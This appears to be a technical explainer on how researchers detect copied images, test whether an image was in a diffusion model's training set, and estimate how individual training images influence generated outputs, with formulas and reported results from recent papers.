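The test's results also depend on what it counts. Majhi and Bagchi tried it on 24 image generators that copied almost nothing and four that copied a lot. When they counted how many outputs were nearer to a training image than to an outside one, the test flagged all four copiers but also seven of the others. When they counted only near-duplicates, it flagged only the four copiers. The seven may have depended slightly on their training images without reproducing them.

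A tool should also come with an error rate and an explanation of which error it measures. *LCMem* (2025), a detector of copied images, sets its cut-off so that 5% of 2,000 photographs held back from training still score above it. At that rate, if a model copies once in a million outputs, checking a million outputs would turn up about 50,000 false alarms and roughly one real copy. The cut-off also needs to rise as the training set grows, because a larger set offers more chances for an accidental match.

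The share of reported matches that are wrong is a better figure for a list of suspected copies. Majhi and Bagchi controlled this share in an audit of 61 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is known to reproduce. For each picture, they generated images from prompts that trigger the copying and took the median similarity between the outputs and the picture. They did the same for 300 captions whose pictures the model had not memorised, and ranked each suspect's median against these 300.

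With the expected share of false matches held to 5%, the audit confirmed 36 of the 61 suspects. As a check, the audit was run 20,000 times with 61 control pictures treated as suspects, and it confirmed at least one of them in only 0.01% of those trials.

This approach also avoids the problem with captions, because its controls are images generated from ordinary captions and compared with the pictures those captions describe. But the result depends on one benchmark and one family of models, and the audit needs the suspected training images.

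Finally, the tool must be able to report that no training image matches. *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) accepts the nearest training image only if the second nearest is more than 1.82 times as far away. A picture of a blue sky fails this test because many other skies are equally near. The paper removes duplicates from the set before searching, because two files of the same picture would be equally close and the rule would reject a true copy.

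A result of "none" means only that the tool found no copy. Majhi and Bagchi did not confirm 25 of the 61 known copies in their audit, partly because they used the median similarity across outputs, which misses a picture that the model reproduces only occasionally. When they used the highest similarity among 12 outputs instead, and treated the controls the same way, they confirmed about 46. Someone looking for a rare copy should therefore ask for many outputs from the same prompt, the best match among them, and the best match from the same number of outputs for pictures the model hasn't memorised.

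## Testing whether an image was in the training set

A model can learn from an image without reproducing it, so a search for copies can't settle whether the image was in the training set. Membership inference runs the image through the model and checks whether the model responds as it does to images it was trained on. This can help an owner find out whether a company used their work.

### Lower error on familiar pictures

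A diffusion model tends to estimate the noise added to its training images more accurately than the noise added to images it has never seen. The simplest test runs one training step on the image in question without updating the network. If the squared error of the noise estimate is below a chosen threshold, the test classifies the image as part of the training set.

In *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, Hu and Pang (2023) ran this test at each of the 1,000 noise steps on a model trained on 1,000 face photographs. At step 200, the test separated the training photographs from 1,000 others without a mistake. Its accuracy fell to 53% at step 800, close to the 50% expected from guessing, because that much noise leaves little of the picture.

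Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, explain the signal using the weighted average of training images that a perfectly trained network would compute. At low noise, the average for a training image is almost exactly that image. For an unseen image, it is a blend of similar training images, which usually differs from the unseen one.

The blend can also match by accident. Do and Alabi give the example of a training set with two "images", the numbers −1 and 1, and a suspect "image" of 0. The average of −1 and 1 is 0, so a perfectly trained network would reconstruct the suspect exactly without ever having seen it. Their test therefore adds a second quantity. Apart from a constant factor, it estimates

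$$M=\|\bar x-x^*\|^2+\sum_i w_i\,\|x^{(i)}-\bar x\|^2$$

Here $x^*$ is the image being tested, $w_i$ is the weight of training image $x^{(i)}$, and $\bar x$ is the weighted average. The sum on the right measures the spread of the contributing images. In the example, the reconstruction error is 0 but the spread is 1, whereas both would be close to 0 for a real training image. The tester doesn't have the training images, so DIME estimates the spread by changing the tested image slightly and measuring how much the network's output shifts.

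### Measures and access

Researchers usually report two figures for a test. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the test scores a random training image higher than a random image from outside the set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

The other figure is the share of training images that the test finds at a fixed false-positive rate. Researchers set the cut-off so that, for example, only 1% of images from outside the training set pass, then count how many training images pass. Guessing would find 1% of them. This figure matters more for an accusation that a particular image was used, because a test can have a respectable AUROC and still never support a confident answer about any one image.

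Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires many images from outside the training set. Hu and Pang report that their test found every training photograph at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, but they had only 1,000 outside photographs, so a single false positive would have meant a rate of 0.1%. Finding no false positives in 1,000 photographs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

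Most tests need the network's noise estimates for images to which the tester has added noise. Anyone can get these estimates from a model with published weights, such as Stable Diffusion. Commercial services usually return only finished images, which rules out these tests.

### Easy pictures that pass for training images

Simple images are easy to denoise whether or not the model was trained on them. In *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, Joseph and Hoshen (2026) found that even at the most revealing noise level, the errors on training images and outside images from CIFAR-10 overlapped by 45%. A simple outside image often had a lower error than a complicated training image.

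Their best remedy applies to *fine-tuned* models, which someone has made by training an existing model further on a smaller collection. The tester calculates the error on the suspect picture with the fine-tuned model and again with the original:

$$r=\log L_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\log L_{\text{original}}$$

The same pictures are difficult for the fine-tuned model and the earlier one, so the subtraction removes the difficulty and leaves the effect of fine-tuning. On Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on three small collections, this method found 90.6% to 96.9% of the training images at a 1% false-positive rate with one run of each model per picture, and 96.6% to 99.8% with ten runs of each. It didn't need the captions, but it needs the earlier model and can't detect images that the earlier model was trained on.

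When there is no earlier model, Joseph and Hoshen compare an image's error at one noise level with the average of its errors at a noisier level and a cleaner one. A difficult image has high errors at all three, while being in the training set mainly lowers the error at the middle level. On CIFAR-10, this test found 62.3% of training images at a 1% false-positive rate, twice as many as the best earlier test they tried.

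### How the signal fades with more data

Hu and Pang also trained models on 10,000 and 30,000 photographs from the same face collection, FFHQ. At step 200, with a false-positive rate of 10%, their test found all the training photographs in the set of 1,000, more than 65% in the set of 10,000 and about 15% in the set of 30,000. Random guessing would have found 10% of the training photographs in each set.

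This is early evidence from a simple test, and the models differed in more than the number of training images. Every model trained for 500,000 steps, so each photograph in the largest set was used about a thirtieth as often as each one in the smallest. If Bonnaire and colleagues' estimate of about 300 steps per photograph applies here, only the model with the smallest set had trained for long enough to start copying. The test still identified most of the 10,000 photographs in the middle set, so membership inference can probably detect a training image well before the model reproduces it.

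Joseph and Hoshen's models come closer to separating the effect of training set size from that of repetition, because all of them made about 4,000 passes through their training images. At a 1% false-positive rate, their single-model test identified 62.3% of 25,000 training images from CIFAR-10, but only 12.3% of 50,000 from Tiny ImageNet and 9.6% of 50,000 from STL-10. The datasets also contain different kinds of images, so doubling the training set size may not explain all of the drop.

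Training a model on the same images more times makes them easier to detect, even when the training set stays the same size. Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 Flickr photographs. At a 1% false-positive rate, their test identified about 35% of the photographs after 32 passes through the set and 87.5% after 64.

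### Fine-tuned and pretrained models

That test, LoFIT, uses the caption as well as the picture. During training the network learns to remove noise from each image with the help of its caption, so for a training image the original caption should already work about as well as any other. LoFIT keeps the noisy picture the same, changes the caption, and checks whether the network's estimate starts to move towards the real noise:

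$$v=\frac{\langle r,\delta\rangle}{\|\delta\|}$$

Here $r$ is the error in the noise estimate with the original caption, and $\delta$ is the change in the estimate when another caption replaces it. Suppose the real noise in one pixel is 0.50, and the network estimates 0.60 with the original caption and 0.55 with another. Then $r=0.10$, $\delta=-0.05$ and $v=-0.10$, so the other caption reduces the error. LoFIT averages $v$ over many captions and noise levels. Training images tend to have higher averages, because other captions reduce their error less.

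| Model | AUROC | Training images found |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned on 10,000 photographs | 0.935 | 45.4% at 1% false positives |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, as pretrained | 0.602 | 10.1% at 5% false positives |

Of the eight tests that Cha and colleagues compared on the pretrained model, LoFIT had the highest AUROC. The simple error test scored 0.527.

The two models differ in more than training set size. Fine-tuning used each photograph about 32 times (20,000 updates of 16 images each, spread over 10,000 photographs). Stable Diffusion 1.4 trained on 160 million images, by Carlini and colleagues' count, and 32 passes over them would take 320 million updates of the same size. Pretraining almost certainly used most images far fewer times. The fine-tuning photographs were also the last images the network trained on.

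The outside images also differed between the two models. For the fine-tuned model, Cha and colleagues split one collection at random, so the training and outside images were alike. For the pretrained model, the outside images came from a later web crawl, and their captions matched them less closely than the training images' captions did. Before the researchers corrected for this, a score that measured only how well each image fitted its caption, without using Stable Diffusion, reached an AUROC of 0.668, higher than LoFIT's 0.602. After they matched the two groups on caption fit, the same score fell to 0.503.

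LoFIT also depends on knowing the caption that the developer used. When a captioning program wrote new captions, the AUROC for the 10,000 Flickr photographs fell from 0.935 to between 0.64 and 0.68, depending on the new captions. Artists usually don't know what text a web crawler saved with their pictures.

### Testing a model from its outputs alone

*Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SD-MIA, a test for services that return only finished images. The test rewrites the suspect picture's caption by changing its wording, style or subject, and generates ten images from each version. It then compares the closest results with the suspect picture and checks how much the likeness depends on the exact caption. The test relies on the idea that a model produces roughly the same picture from a training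 caption and its near variants, but more varied pictures from an unfamiliar caption.

Qi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.659 for SD-MIA on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Cha and colleagues ran the same method on the same model and got 0.571. (At a 5% false-positive rate it found slightly more training images than LoFIT, 11.2% against 10.1%.)

Part of the gap comes from the choice of outside images. Cha and colleagues' version of SD-MIA scored 0.611 against all 9,578 outside images in the benchmark and 0.571 against the 6,400 that matched the training images in caption fit. The rest may come from differences in the image samples or the implementation.

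They then compared the 6,400 matched outside images with the 3,178 they had left out. Neither group was in the training set, yet SD-MIA told them apart with an AUROC of 0.635. Its AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.52, about chance, on the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the training images had left a much stronger trace. These results suggest that some of what SD-MIA detects in the pretrained model is a difference between groups of pictures rather than membership.

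For newer systems, Qi and colleagues built a benchmark using LAION-2B pictures as the training images and Flickr photographs published after 1 January 2025 as the outside images. SD-MIA scored 0.669 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and beat an earlier method on DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. But the two groups of images differ in source and date, and Qi and colleagues had to assume that the LAION pictures were in Stable Diffusion 3.5's training set, because Stability AI hasn't named the collections it used. In their check, a simple classifier could hardly distinguish the two groups (51.8% accuracy). This is only partly reassuring, because the same check gave 53.3% on the older benchmark, where the groups differed noticeably in how well the captions fit the pictures.

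### What a positive result is worth

A positive result raises the probability that the picture was in the training set, and how far depends on the probability beforehand. If that is $\pi$, and the test finds a share $T$ of training images at a false-positive rate of $F$, then after a positive result the probability is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

For LoFIT on the pretrained model, $T$ is 0.101 and $F$ is 0.05. Starting from 10%, the result is $0.0101/(0.0101+0.045)$, or about 18%.

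| Test and model | Found | False positives | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoFIT, pretrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 10.1% | 5% | 18% | 67% |
| SD-MIA on the same model, in Qi and colleagues' tests | 13.7% | 5% | 23% | 73% |
| DIME, a model trained on ImageNet | 14.3% | 1% | 61% | 93% |
| LoFIT, fine-tuned on 10,000 photographs | 45.4% | 1% | 83% | 98% |
| Comparison with the original model, fine-tuned on Flickr photographs | 96.9% | 1% | 91% | 99% |

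A positive result from the pretrained model is weak evidence that an image was in the training set. It is about twice as likely for a training image as for any other image, so it raises a starting probability of 50% to about 67%. A negative result is even weaker evidence, lowering the same starting probability to 49%.

The figures for the fine-tuned models are strong enough to persuade most people, but relying on them for the disputed picture means assuming that the experiment's false-positive rate also applies to it.

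### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can justify that assumption for a large commercial model. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the test would still be positive if the developer had trained the same model without this picture. Measuring it would require training such models many times, but an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training set or the exact procedure, and usually can't afford even one training run.

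Researchers therefore estimate the false-positive rate by running the test on other pictures that they know were not in the training set. Zhang and colleagues use a made-up case to show how far off this estimate can be. In their example, a model trained without picture $x$ has a low error on $x$ half of the time, because of random variation between training runs, but always has a high error on every other picture outside its training set. A tester who tries those other pictures will measure a false-positive rate of zero, although the real rate for $x$ is 50%.

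The images known to be outside the training set may also differ from the image being tested, most often because they are newer. Choosing images published just before and just after the developer's cut-off date reduces this problem but limits the test to images from a short period. The developer may also have stopped collecting from the site that published them long before the cut-off.

Another approach compares the published work with versions that its author never released. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still have a lower error on "Harry Potter", because so many other web pages mention him. Similarly, a model trained on parodies of Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might have a low error on the original without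 having trained on it.

Their argument shows that the false-positive rate is unknown, so it could still be low. The argument is weaker for fine-tuned models, because the original model is often public and training can take as few as 20,000 updates, as in Cha and colleagues' experiment. An investigator could fine-tune the original many times on comparable pictures, without the disputed one, and count how often the test still gives a positive result. This would only approximate the rate, because the developer's fine-tuning set may be secret. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference where researchers control the training, and as a way to choose, with little computation, which pictures to check more thoroughly.

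### False positives among near neighbours

Even a false-positive rate that is accurate on average can greatly understate how often a test wrongly flags pictures that resemble a training image. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories instead of generating them. They took the CIFAR-10 images that a test had flagged most confidently as training images, and searched another public collection for the most similar pictures of the same category, none of which were in the training set.

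Across the three strongest tests and the models they were tried on, the false-positive rate was from 3 to more than 1,800 times higher on these neighbours than on ordinary pictures from outside the training set. The largest increase, in one test, was from about 0.003% to about 5%.

Rezaei and Liu imagine a trial in which an investigator gives the judge a list of pictures that the defendant supposedly trained on and reports that the test has a low false-positive rate. The defendant then collects pictures that closely resemble those on the list but that everyone agrees were never in the training set. If the test flags many of these as well, the judge has reason to throw it out. Rezaei and Liu cite firearm matching, where examiners' false-positive rate was 0.02% in studies that always included the right gun and 1.5% in one that didn't.

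They conclude that these tests are more reliable at detecting which kinds of picture a model has memorised than which exact pictures. Their numbers can't be assumed to hold for diffusion models, but Do and Alabi's example of the unseen picture inside a cluster gives a reason to expect the same problem there. It would affect artists who work in a popular style and photographers of famous buildings, because many other pictures resemble theirs.

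### Pooling many pictures by one owner

Someone who owns many pictures can test them together. For example, a photographer might run LoFIT on 1,000 pictures at a 5% false-positive rate. About 50 should test positive, give or take 7, if none were in the pretrained model's training set, and about 101 if all were. No single result means much, but a total near 101 would be hard to explain by chance.

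If a test's scores follow bell curves of equal width for training images and outside images, the AUROC for the average score of $L$ independent pictures is

$$\text{AUROC}_L=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{L}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. An AUROC of 0.602 for one picture corresponds to about 0.92 for 30 pictures and 0.995 for 100.

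Qi and colleagues pooled SD-MIA scores over sets of 30 images and got an AUROC above 0.95. They calculated significance with the procedure from Copyrighted Data Identification (CDI), a 2025 method by Jan Dubiński and colleagues for testing a whole collection at once.

Pooling averages out random errors, but it also makes any systematic difference between the groups easier to mistake for evidence of training. By the same formula, the AUROC of 0.635 between two groups of pictures that the model had not trained on would rise to 0.97 with 30 pictures. A photographer whose pictures are unusually plain might get 101 positives out of 1,000 because the false-positive rate for plain pictures is 10%. The comparison pictures should therefore be as similar as possible to the suspect ones, ideally unpublished work by the same person from the same period. Even these may differ, since people tend to publish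 their best pictures.

The calculation also assumes that either all or none of the pictures were in the training set. If a crawler saved only a tenth of the photographer's 1,000 pictures, the expected number of positives would be about 55, which is too close to 50 to show anything.

### Marks planted before publication

Zhang and colleagues' own solution is to make the comparison fair in advance. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. Later, the publisher would measure the model's error on the real number and on all the alternatives, and check where the real one ranks. If the model never trained on the article, the real number has no advantage over the others. With $|\mathcal X|$ possible marks, the chance that the real one ranks among the best $k$ is therefore

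$$\text{false-positive rate}\le\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

Nobody needs to know the training set or retrain the model, because the publisher made the random choice and knows its odds.

The same design could work for pictures. A photographer could prepare 1,000 faint patterns, choose one at random and add it to every picture before publishing it. If the photographer accused a model's developer only when the chosen pattern gave the lowest error of the 1,000, the chance of a false accusation would be at most 1 in 1,000.

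The limit holds only if the choice of mark affects the model in no other way. Nobody should have a reason to imitate or discuss the mark, so Zhang and colleagues suggest meaningless text that only a crawler would read. If the model learned the mark from another site's copy of the picture, the test would correctly show that the marked picture was in the training set, but it wouldn't show that the company took it from the photographer's website.

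The formula doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. Stable Diffusion and similar models compress pictures before training on them, and Qi and colleagues argue that this compression removes most small variations, so a faint pattern may not survive. One marked picture among hundreds of millions would probably leave as little trace as any other picture, but the same mark on thousands of pictures has a better chance of being detected. For text, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which a hidden watermark was detectable when only 5% of the training text carried it.

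Marks can't help with pictures that companies have already collected. For those, Zhang and colleagues accept one other kind of proof, making the model reproduce the work. The false-positive rate is then roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible outputs. A detailed portrait generated from a name is strong evidence, because a model that wasn't trained on it could have produced countless other portraits, whereas a plain blue sky is weak evidence, because such pictures vary little.

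## Estimating influence without retraining

At best, membership inference shows that an image was in the training set, not whether it influenced a particular output. For an ordinary model, which has no components to switch off, measuring that influence exactly requires retraining without the image. Several methods try to use the finished model to estimate the result of retraining. They all need the training images, and nearly all need the model's weights, so usually only the developer can run them.

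### Influence functions

Training adjusts a network's weights to minimize the average loss over the training images, where the loss is the squared error of the noise estimate. If one image counted slightly less in that average, the best weights would shift slightly, and calculus gives the direction and size of that shift. Extending the shift in a straight line until the image counts for nothing estimates the effect of deleting the image.

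Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, adapted this old statistical idea to diffusion models. For a training image $x_j$ and a generated image $\hat x$, the estimated effect of the deletion is

$$\Delta m\approx\frac1N\,\nabla m(\hat x)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x_j)$$

Here $m$ is the quantity being tracked, usually the model's loss on the generated image. The gradient $\nabla\ell(x_j)$ has one number per network weight, which is the rate at which the training image's loss changes as that weight increases. The Hessian $H$ is a table of how sharply the average loss curves around the best weights. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives a shift of the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is flat and small where it curves sharply. Multiplying by $\nabla m(\hat x)$ converts the shift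 into a change in $m$. A positive result means the model would have a higher loss on the generated image without $x_j$.

A model can be as simple as a single number, the average of its training data. Suppose 100 numbers average 50 and one of them is 80. With half the squared distance as the loss, the gradient for the 80 is $50-80=-30$ and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that deleting the 80 changes the average by $-30/100=-0.30$. The true change is $-0.303$. If there were 10,000 numbers with the same average, the predicted change from deleting the 80 would be $-0.003$.

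The formula fits real networks less well. Its derivation assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss, but training a diffusion model normally stops long before that, because a model at the minimum would copy its training images. The loss is also an indirect measure, since a change in the loss on an image doesn't always mean that the model would generate a different image (*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*).

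### Comparing gradients

The formula is also far too large to compute directly. A diffusion model with 35.7 million weights, a size used for CIFAR-10, has a Hessian with about 1.3 quadrillion entries. Storing one gradient for each of 50,000 training images would take about 7 terabytes. Gradient methods differ mainly in how they shrink the Hessian and the gradients, and in which function they differentiate.

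*TRAK* shortens every gradient to perhaps 32,768 numbers by multiplying it by the same random matrix, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then scores a training image by the similarity between its shortened gradient and the generated image's, corrected for curvature. A training image scores highly if the same changes to the weights would help or harm the model on both images.

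*D-TRAK* keeps TRAK's procedure but differentiates the squared size of the network's output instead of the loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call such substitutions theoretically incorrect, yet D-TRAK does much better than TRAK in tests. A later variant, *DAS*, rescales the gradients so that images with unusually large ones don't dominate the ranking.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues' own method, *K-FAC influence*, avoids random shortening and approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. A layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has 589,824 weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 350 billion entries. K-FAC replaces that part with two 768-by-768 tables, one for the inputs and one for the outputs, which have about 1.2 million entries in all. The researchers report that their method outperformed earlier ones without special tuning.

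### Unlearning the generated image

*Attribution by Unlearning*, a 2024 method, turns the question round. It makes the model forget the generated image, then checks which training images the model now handles worse. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe it in two steps:

$$\theta'=\theta_0+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat x),\qquad \text{score}(x_j)=\ell(x_j;\theta')-\ell(x_j;\theta_0)$$

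Here $\theta_0$ denotes the original weights, $\alpha$ sets the size of the update, and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which stands in for the Hessian and limits changes to weights the other images depend on. The first step raises the loss on the generated image. The second measures how much the loss on each training image rises as a result, and a large rise suggests that the training image was influential.

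The reversal works because influence is symmetric in this approximation. For a small step, the score is about $\frac{\alpha}{N}\nabla\ell(x_j)^{\top}F^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat x)$, which is the influence formula with $F$ in place of $H$ and a different constant. The method needs only one altered model for the whole training set and no stored gradients. Even so, tracing one generated image takes two hours with a training set of 100,000 images.

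*Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026) proposes MUCS, an unlearning method. It continues ordinary training while raising the loss on the generated image, and stops when that loss is close to an untrained network's. It then measures how much each training image's loss changed relative to the size of the loss, using the same noise every time. Using different noise for each measurement lowered the method's test scores by about 19%, because an image's loss varies so much with the noise.

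Attribution by Unlearning did barely better than chance on three image collections in Serrà and colleagues' comparison, but Wang and colleagues call it one of the leading methods. Serrà and colleagues tested their own implementation and tuned it only on CIFAR-10, which may explain some of the disagreement. Developers should therefore test these methods on the model they want to use them with.

### Fast versions

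Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per image, so they can't run two hours of computation for each one. Wang and colleagues ran a slightly improved version of the slow method on 5,000 generated images, then trained a small network to predict the method's rankings. With this network, tracing an image takes a few seconds, using an ordinary similarity search with features trained to predict influence instead of resemblance.

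To save time, they ranked only the 10,000 training images that looked most like each generated image, so the network learned little about influential images that look quite different. They also applied the method to Stable Diffusion, but retraining that model repeatedly would have taken too much computation, so they could check only whether the fast ranking matched the slow one. This check could not reveal errors in the slow method.

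*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* introduces a slow method, *TID*, and a fast one, *TIDE*. TID estimates how much removing a training image would change the network's output on noisy versions of the generated picture:

$$\tau(x_j)=\mathbb E\left[w\,\big\|F_\theta(\hat x_{\text{noisy}})-F_{\theta\setminus j}(\hat x_{\text{noisy}})\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the network, $F_{\theta\setminus j}$ is the network retrained without image $j$, and $w$ is a weight that depends on the noise level. The average is over many noise levels and noise samples. TID estimates the difference from gradients and K-FAC tables, without any retraining.

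TIDE learns to reproduce TID's rankings from signals that the diffusion model already computes while processing an image. Preparing TIDE took 4 to 10 hours on one graphics card. It then ranked the whole training set in milliseconds, faster than the model could generate the image, and its rankings correlated with TID's at 0.86 to 0.89. TIDE works only for the model and training set it learned from.

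TID's scores rank training images by influence but don't measure how large that influence is. The method rescales all gradients to the same length and drops several terms of the formula, because these changes improved the rankings or didn't affect them. So even the top score doesn't show whether deleting that image from the training set would change the generated picture at all.

### Testing scores on random halves

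Researchers commonly test these methods with the *linear datamodelling score*. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* uses it as follows.

1. Draw 64 random halves of the training set.
2. Train three models on each half, with different random seeds, and average their losses on the generated image.
3. For each half, add up the attribution scores of the images in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that half.
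4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 64 predictions and the 64 measured losses, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

Averaged over 1,000 generated images, the correlations were:

| Method | CIFAR-2 (5,000 images) | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| TRAK | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Patch comparison, no model needed | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
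| D-TRAK | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The patch comparison, the paper's own method, uses the patch version of the weighted average to score training images by how closely their patches match the generated picture's. Because it does not use the model, it gives a picture the same scores for every model trained on the same images.

Even D-TRAK's correlations are low, and they are lower for generated images than for real photographs held back from training (0.11 against 0.15 on CIFAR-10). The test may be part of the reason. Two random halves of a large collection contain much the same kinds of picture, so models trained on them have similar losses. Random differences between training runs can then hide the effect of the data, in which case even a perfect method would score below 1.

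### Deleting the top-ranked images

A leave-many-out test checks the generated image itself. The fullest example is in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, which tested seven methods on three datasets. On ArtBench, the researchers trained a model of about 100 million weights on 49,917 artworks and generated 20 images. For each image, each method then picked the 998 artworks (2% of the training set) that it ranked as most influential.

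They deleted all 20 lists at once. Because the lists overlapped, TID's contained 14,231 different artworks, or 28.5% of the training set. They then retrained the model from scratch with the same settings and random seed, regenerated the 20 images from the same noise, and compared them with the originals using four similarity measures. They ran the experiment six times, for 120 generated images in all. As a control, they also deleted artworks at random.

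| How the artworks were chosen | Artworks deleted | Share of training set | Average fall in similarity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16,589 | 33.2% | 2–3% | 0.50 |
| CLIP similarity | 10,349 | 20.7% | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| DINO similarity | 11,857 | 23.8% | 3.7% | 0.57 |
| D-TRAK | 13,874 | 27.8% | 9.8% | 0.72 |
| DAS | 14,262 | 28.6% | 13.7% | 0.80 |
| MUCS | 14,093 | 28.2% | 16.4% | 0.85 |
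| TID | 14,231 | 28.5% | 19.3% | 0.89 |
| TIDE | 14,734 | 29.5% | 13.7% | 0.85 |

The last column is the probability that an image regenerated after the method's deletions differs more from its original than one regenerated after random deletions. (The figure for random deletion is 0.50 by definition.)

Random deletion removed the most artworks and changed the pictures least. TID's deletions visibly changed the composition, style or content, and similarity fell by 28.6% on a measure designed to detect copies. With TID, similarity fell by an average of 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 19.4% on MS-COCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs.

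The top-ranked training images are a poor guide to which method is right. For a generated picture of someone skateboarding, every method ranked skateboarding scenes first, including the two that measure only resemblance.

This design deleted the artworks chosen for all 20 generated images at once, so each image was tested without its own 998 artworks and also without about 13,000 chosen for the other 19. The result therefore doesn't show that deleting 998 artworks would have been enough. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* avoids the problem by retraining separately for each of 60 generated images. On CIFAR-2, where deleting 1,000 images removed 20% of the training set, the typical pixel distance between the old and new pictures was 8.4 with the paper's patch comparison, 7.7 with D-TRAK and 6.7 with CLIP similarity.

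### Why these results are compatible with attribution decay

These methods find training images that matter, but Dai and Gifford found that removing any one source from a large training set usually changes little. Both can be true because tests of these methods delete hundreds or thousands of images together.

Suppose 10,000 numbers have an average of 50, and 1,000 of them are 80s. Deleting one 80 lowers the average by 0.003. Deleting all 1,000 lowers it to 46.7, while deleting 1,000 numbers at random leaves it about the same. A method that ranked the 80s first would easily pass a leave-many-out test, even though each 80 has almost no effect on its own and the order of the 80s within the ranking is meaningless.

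Dai and Gifford conjecture that the network learns the same features from many different pictures. If so, deleting a random third of the collection leaves plenty of pictures with each feature, and the model can still generate the image. Serrà and colleagues deleted 40% of the training images at random and found that the regenerated images were strikingly similar to the originals.

The effect also grows with the number of images deleted. On CIFAR-10, TIDE's AUC was 0.78 when the researchers deleted the top 1% of training images for each output, 0.86 at 2%, 0.91 at 3% and 0.94 at 5%. Even the smallest deletion removed 500 images per output, so these results are not evidence that the top-ranked image was necessary.

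The methods also disagree about which images belong on the list. Serrà and colleagues compared each method's top-ranked images and found that hardly any two methods shared more than 35% of them, even though several of the methods passed the deletion test. Some of the disagreement must be error. But if many similar pictures can replace one another, two different lists can each contain enough of them to change the output when deleted. If someone claims that a particular painting was the source because one method ranked it third, it helps to check where the other methods rank it.

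### Noise between training runs

The influence of a single image is also hard to measure because two models trained on exactly the same data differ a little. They start from different random weights and see the images in a different order. Suppose that this makes the loss on a generated image vary with a standard deviation of $s$, and that removing one training image changes the average loss by $\delta$. Training $R$ models with the image and $R$ without it gives an estimate of $\delta$ with a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/R}$. For the effect to be at least twice its standard error, the experiment needs

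$$R\ge 8\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the image's effect is a tenth of the variation between runs, the experiment needs 800 models trained with the image and 800 without it. If the effect is a hundredth, it needs 80,000 of each. In the influence formula, the effect shrinks as $1/N$, so with ten times as much data the experiment would need 100 times as many models if $s$ stayed the same. Pai and colleagues' measurements suggest that the variation between runs doesn't disappear with more data.

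*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* reduces the noise by using the same random seed for both models. Some noise remains because deleting images changes the training batches. Deleting thousands of well-chosen images has an effect on the picture several times larger than the 2–3% change after random deletion, so the remaining noise hardly matters in that case.

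Gradient methods score every training image using one trained model, so the scores depend on the randomness of that model's training run. Another run on the same data would give different weights and different scores. An image with a tiny influence could easily move thousands of places in the ranking, or its score could change from positive to negative. A score for one image should therefore come with its range over several training runs. Adding up the scores of a large group of images averages out much of this noise, but not any error that all the scores share.

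### Attributing an image to a group

If the influence belongs to the group, it makes sense to test groups directly, as *GUDA* does for object classes and artistic styles. The exact test would retrain the model without each group in turn. To save time, *GUDA* starts from the model trained on all the images and briefly trains it further to unlearn one group at a time.

Unlearning trains the model to produce something else in place of what it forgets. A model without prompts is trained to turn a noisy picture from the unwanted group into similar pictures from the other groups. For a text-to-image model, the method keeps the subject of the prompt and changes the style. Given a prompt for a dog in the unwanted style, for example, the model learns to make the picture that the original model would have made of a dog in another, usually similar, style. A second term in the training objective keeps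 the network's behaviour on the remaining groups close to the original.

The method then compares how well the two models explain the generated image:

$$\text{score}_k(\hat x)=\text{ELBO}(\hat x;\theta_{\text{full}})-\text{ELBO}(\hat x;\theta_{\text{without }k})$$

The ELBO, or evidence lower bound, is a computable lower limit on the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to an image. A high score means the image becomes less likely once group $k$ is removed from the model.

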